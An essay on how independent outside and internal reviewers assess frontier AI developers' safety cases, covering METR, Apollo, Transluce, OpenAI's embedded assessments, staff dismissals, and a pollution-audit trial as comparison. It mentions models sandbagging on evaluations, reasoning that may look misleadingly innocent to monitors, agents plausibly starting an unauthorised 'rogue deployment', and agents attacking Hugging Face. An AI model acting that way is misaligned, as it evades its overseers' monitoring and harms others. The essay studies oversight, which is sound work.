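### The case for self-assessment

Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could not tell which teams would use Gemini, what oversight applied to those teams, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Someone inside the company could have answered many of these questions in an afternoon. The reviewers also spent part of their time reconstructing descriptions of the system and its hazards that DeepMind may already have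 had.

Knowledge inside a company can also be scattered. While reviewing the 2025 pilot report, METR asked questions that helped Anthropic notice internal misunderstandings about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic had the relevant facts but didn't notice the confusion until METR asked.

Speed is a stronger reason for developers to assess their own cases before a release than after it. Six people working about one day a week took three months to complete one round of reviewing DeepMind's case, or about four months of one person's work. A developer that releases new models every few months can't wait that long each time. But its own staff are under the same time pressure. In their work on what decision-makers understand, Barrett and colleagues warn that pressure for faster development is reducing scrutiny.

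As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a system write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a short safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. This person must be able to explain the argument, predict what would happen under different conditions and say what would change their mind. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Such a statement might have exposed the presumption of safety behind the Nimrod case, because an official could hardly claim to understand the risk from hazards that nobody had classified. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

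The strongest argument for self-assessment is that it keeps responsibility with the developer. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, who otherwise strongly advocate outside scrutiny, recommend that developers write their own cases and take responsibility for them. If an outside firm wrote the case, the developer's engineers could treat it as a document to obtain rather than an account of what they must get right. The developer is also the only party that can redesign the model or withhold it. These reasons support having developers write safety cases, but not having them make the final judgement on those cases.

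### Internal review and Anthropic's trust

One of several internal checks at Anthropic is its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, a group of employees who test the company's safety claims. For the 2025 pilot, the team reviewed a nearly complete draft. According to Anthropic (2025), the team could read all the text redacted from the public version, and the company asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic then made further edits in response to the reviews. It also gave METR the team's unredacted draft review (METR, 2025).

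This team can reduce confirmation bias, because its job is to find faults in an argument it did not write. It also has access that few outsiders get. But its members work for Anthropic, so the financial interest remains. Sharing the draft review with METR helped because it let an outside reader see which objections the company's own critics had raised and whether the final report answered them. Anthropic also published a review by the team alongside the report, so the public can make a similar comparison.

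Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its August report. As thezvi notes, Claude raised the concern that a company that knows which measurements it will take may improve the measurements instead of the model's behaviour. Claude owns no shares in Anthropic, and it did criticise its developer here. But Anthropic trained Claude and wrote the report about Claude models, so any bias from training could affect both the behaviour under review and the review itself.

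Employees who disagree with a decision can also turn to internal reporting channels. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of its safety policy and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels protect someone who sees the company breaking a rule, but they are less useful to someone who thinks a survey question was badly worded, because a weak argument may not break any rule.

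The most formally independent check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes it as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The trust appoints its own new members, most recently Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

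The trust had not requested a review of the August report when the report appeared, according to thezvi and The Next Web. It could still do so, since METR's review of the automated research section also came out months after the report it assessed. The lack of a request does not show that the trustees were negligent, because they may have thought the report sound or planned to wait for the next one. But they learn about the company largely through Anthropic, which must brief them regularly. If those briefings rest on the same assumptions as the report, the trustees may see no reason to ask for a review when one is most needed. Under a fixed rule requiring outside review of every report, or of a random selection, reviews would not depend on what the company had told the trustees.

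## How independent outside reviewers are

Outside reviewers can help correct for bias inside a company, but they can depend on the company too. They may need its money, its permission to publish, or another invitation to review. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a reviewer can be more independent in some respects than in others.

R-BED, the method that Srivastava proposes for rating claims about AI systems, assigns one of four levels to whoever produces the evidence:

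- **I0:** the team that builds or operates the system.
- **I1:** a different team that answers to the same managers.
- **I2:** an independent unit of the same organisation that answers to different managers.
- **I3:** an outsider whose income does not depend on the result.

When a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, R-BED's rules forbid relying on I0 evidence alone. The person who authorises the system also cannot be the evaluation owner or the business owner. The evidence rule sets a low minimum, because tests by a neighbouring team with the same manager would satisfy it. Srivastava is stricter about safeguards, giving them the top rating only after an I2 or I3 party has verified the measurements of how well they work.

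Srivastava also warns that independence "qualifies evidence; it does not make it correct". If an outside team reran DeepMind's awareness tasks on Gemini, its results would count as I3. But nine of the eleven tasks would still follow one pattern, and a model that sandbagged for DeepMind would probably sandbag for the outside team too. The team's independence would only make it less likely that the testers' wish for a reassuring result had biased the findings.

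None of the scale's four levels fits a consulting firm that sells other services to the developer, because such a firm is external but commercially dependent. The scale also puts an outsider who has read one published paper at the same level as one who has spent months with the company's code. To judge a review, a reader needs to know who paid for it, what the reviewers could see, who controlled what they published, and how much they could verify.

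### Four reviews on different terms

The table compares four arrangements. In the first three, reviewers examined a developer's argument. In the fourth, METR ran its own tests and reached its own conclusion about the risk.

| Review | What the reviewers worked from | Company's control over publication | What they took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Published documents, with brief contact at the start and end | Could comment on a draft | DeepMind's account of its tests |
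| Anthropic's weapons finding for Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Published documents | No confidential material to protect | Anthropic's account of its tests |
| METR's pilot review of Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and one structured staff interview | Reviewed the text before publication | Many of Anthropic's answers |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Its own tests of internal models, and confidential information from four companies | Could redact information or withdraw, but not veto the report | Much of what the companies told it about their operations |

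The six reviewers of DeepMind's case were free to write what they liked but knew little about the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top-level claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no regular way to ask questions in between. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing risk analysis, and continued only once they had it.

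The reviewers worried that published criticism might discourage developers from releasing safety cases, and they took care to keep theirs constructive. Even a reviewer with no contract depends on companies continuing to publish. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, also helped to create the review's method and founded Adelard, the firm that developed the notation DeepMind's argument often failed to follow. These ties gave him some reason to favour that notation, but no reason to want Gemini to look safe or unsafe.

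The review of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much outsiders can learn from public documents. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside researchers agreed that this conclusion was probably right, but noted that it relied heavily on the judgement of a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times more resources than the model.

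The reviewers couldn't find out whether this had affected the result, because Anthropic had not published enough detail. They objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside testing for chemical and biological weapons risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy. Their agreement with the finding adds only a little support, since they saw only the evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish.

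METR saw much more when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025. It received the unredacted draft, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and some of the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about Claude Opus 4. It also shared a messaging channel with Anthropic's staff and had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about an early version of the model.

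METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm or deny. One assumption was that the model had never appeared to sandbag during training. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers so that they could point out any errors they knew of. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

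A misunderstanding within Anthropic about its training methods affected one of these answers, and METR's questions brought it to light. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, then found that this might be wrong and revised parts of its report. A company can therefore give a wrong answer on a checklist without trying to deceive anyone, and here the follow-up questions mattered more than the original reply.

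METR tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic appealed for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview when it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. Suppose one of the answers was wrong and one employee in ten knew it. A single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss the error 90% of the time, so an interview that revealed nothing would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of the answer. Twenty such interviews would together have a ratio of about 8. But volunteers are not a random sample, and those with something awkward to report may be more or less likely to come forward.

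Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, but METR could not directly confirm them. METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review.

Anthropic also had some control over the text. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it reviewed METR's document before publication, though it requested no changes. METR understood informally that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR also told readers that Anthropic's redactions were small and reasonable, and identified the few that affected its assessment. An outsider who has seen the full text can thus vouch for what the public can't see.

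For its later review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR published both its original assessment and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see which criticisms METR withdrew after Anthropic responded.

### Testing the models directly

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

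The companies had no right to approve this report, which METR called "a meaningful improvement" over earlier agreements that had required approval for certain reports. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR was unusually open about the influence the companies kept. They could remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR pushed back on redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

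Any company could also withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. If a quarter of companies would receive an alarming assessment, and half of those withdrew while all the others stayed, only about 14% of the published assessments would be alarming. METR named four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR could remove this uncertainty by publishing the list of participants at the start.

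METR relied less on the developers' results because it tested the models itself, but the reports on single companies examined one argument in more detail. The two kinds of review complement each other, because a developer could pass an outsider's general tests and still have a poor safety case, or have a good case that those tests barely covered.

### Payment, time and personal ties

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it accepts free computing power for using their products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that this benefit and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. METR also disclosed that it worked in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. It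 has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs potential bias against the skills it needs.

These ties are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Bloomfield pointed out that people with the necessary expertise have probably worked together before. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to an AI company might leave nobody able to understand the evidence.

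Commercial ties are easier to avoid. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership in which staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access like that of employees. Accenture also had an agreement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, neither company addressed the conflict in its press release. Accenture's evaluators may still do careful work, but their employer would have a financial reason to regret a damaging report. At the least, the public should know whether the evaluators answer to anyone responsible for selling Anthropic's products.

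An evaluator who takes no money can still have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days before the model's release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

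Rushed testers are more likely to miss what a model can do, so a model's failure on a rushed test is weaker evidence that it is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power".

### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, where they can examine its systems and talk to its staff over a longer period. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging to bring them in, and promised "employee-like access". According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But people who test a model may learn little about how the company trained it or monitors it.

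OpenAI had also let in outside investigators that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more material than three people could read in that time, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

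Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported both sides of the dispute that followed.

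The former employees called the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said that she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

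OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leadership, including one to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

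The public record isn't enough to tell who is right. Both sides agree that contact with outside evaluators played some part in the dispute, but they disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could have found genuine violations and still have applied its rules more strictly to critics, or it could have good evidence that it can't publish because of privacy or employment law.

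Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make outside reviews less reliable. Reviewers need employees to tell them when an official answer is incomplete, and employees who aren't sure which conversations are safe will probably say less. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees could then tell permitted cooperation from a leak.

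### The terms of OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and the organisations have published some of their terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
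| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | A six-week pilot from early December |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will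 also receive the complete report.

The public will receive less than the committee. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them. The committee would learn about a problem with such a model, but outsiders might not. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

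Apollo's agreement has more protection against selective redaction. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps keep mistaken remarks out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about itself. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is better than staying silent because readers can find out that something is missing.

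Critics objected mainly to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment yet existed, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

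Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much of what assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its criticism against the published terms. Those terms largely support the criticism on staff approval and access. The headline goes further than the evidence, however, because assessors who can publish unfavourable findings and report refusals have some independence, though less than Altman's promise suggested.

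Deeper access can also give a company more to conceal. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR published this alarming conclusion despite its relationship with Anthropic. But it also disclosed that some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk were redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't examine, so its independence matters more here than in a review of a public document.

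### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these arrangements was an experiment, so they can't show how much a reviewer's incentives change the findings. The best evidence comes from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with 473 plants over two years.

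The researchers randomly moved about half of the plants to the new system, in which each plant got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then returned to some plants without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

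Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had recorded readings just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Their more honest reports also led the plants they audited to cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

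This is strong evidence that auditors whom companies choose and pay can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that changing their incentives can help. It is less clear which change helped most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. This matters for AI, where some would be much easier to copy than others.

Central payment alone would do little to make METR or Transluce more independent, since they already take no fees from the companies they assess. They depend on developers mainly for access, which a central fund could not provide. Nobody can measure whether a model has hidden goals, so a second team can't repeat the measurement as a second inspector can with a chimney. A second team could check some parts of a safety case, such as a test score or the number of employees who gave a particular answer in a survey. For matters of judgement,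 it could rate a random sample of claims without seeing the first team's ratings. Comparing the ratings wouldn't show which team was right, but it would reveal assessors who were consistently lenient.

Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors to choose from. Even three would help if some were more lenient than others. Suppose three groups had a 20%, 30% and 60% chance of approving an unsound safety case. A developer that knew this could pick the third group for a 60% chance of approval, while random assignment would reduce the chance to about 37%. But an expert in biological weapons can't stand in for an expert in the internal workings of models, so only one or two groups may be qualified to assess any one claim. If all the groups have close ties to the same companies, assigning them at random won't remove the bias they share.

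Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding a numerical limit, while an AI developer whose reviewers reject its safety case may face only embarrassment. Honest audits might therefore change less in AI than they did in Gujarat, unless a regulator, an insurer or the company's own rules attached consequences to the results.

### Funding and legal rules

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveys the main proposals for organising outside assessment. Some would create a market of private verification organisations that certify that models meet particular requirements. Others would set up a single independent body, give a government agency the power to approve models before release, or place assessors inside companies.

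Who should pay is partly a separate question. If developers chose and paid private certifiers, they would recreate the old system in Gujarat, and certifiers would have a reason to compete on leniency. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund, whose managers would pick the assessor and set the fee. Someone other than the developers would need to appoint those managers. Grants from charities would avoid using developers' money but may be less stable, and donors can have their own strong views about AI risk. A government agency could use public money and compel developers to give access, though it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

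Most current commitments leave these choices to the developer. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord is voluntary. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require them to use any, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. Customers and journalists can still compare developers' disclosures, but the act doesn't set a standard for evaluators' independence.

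The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but NPR reports that the Act only recommends using outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice go further and agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds no suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a shortage reduces outside testing just when more developers need it.

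A legal requirement can also fail because it covers too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law on frontier AI could also be too narrow if it required an outside assessor but let the developer choose which claims the assessor examines.
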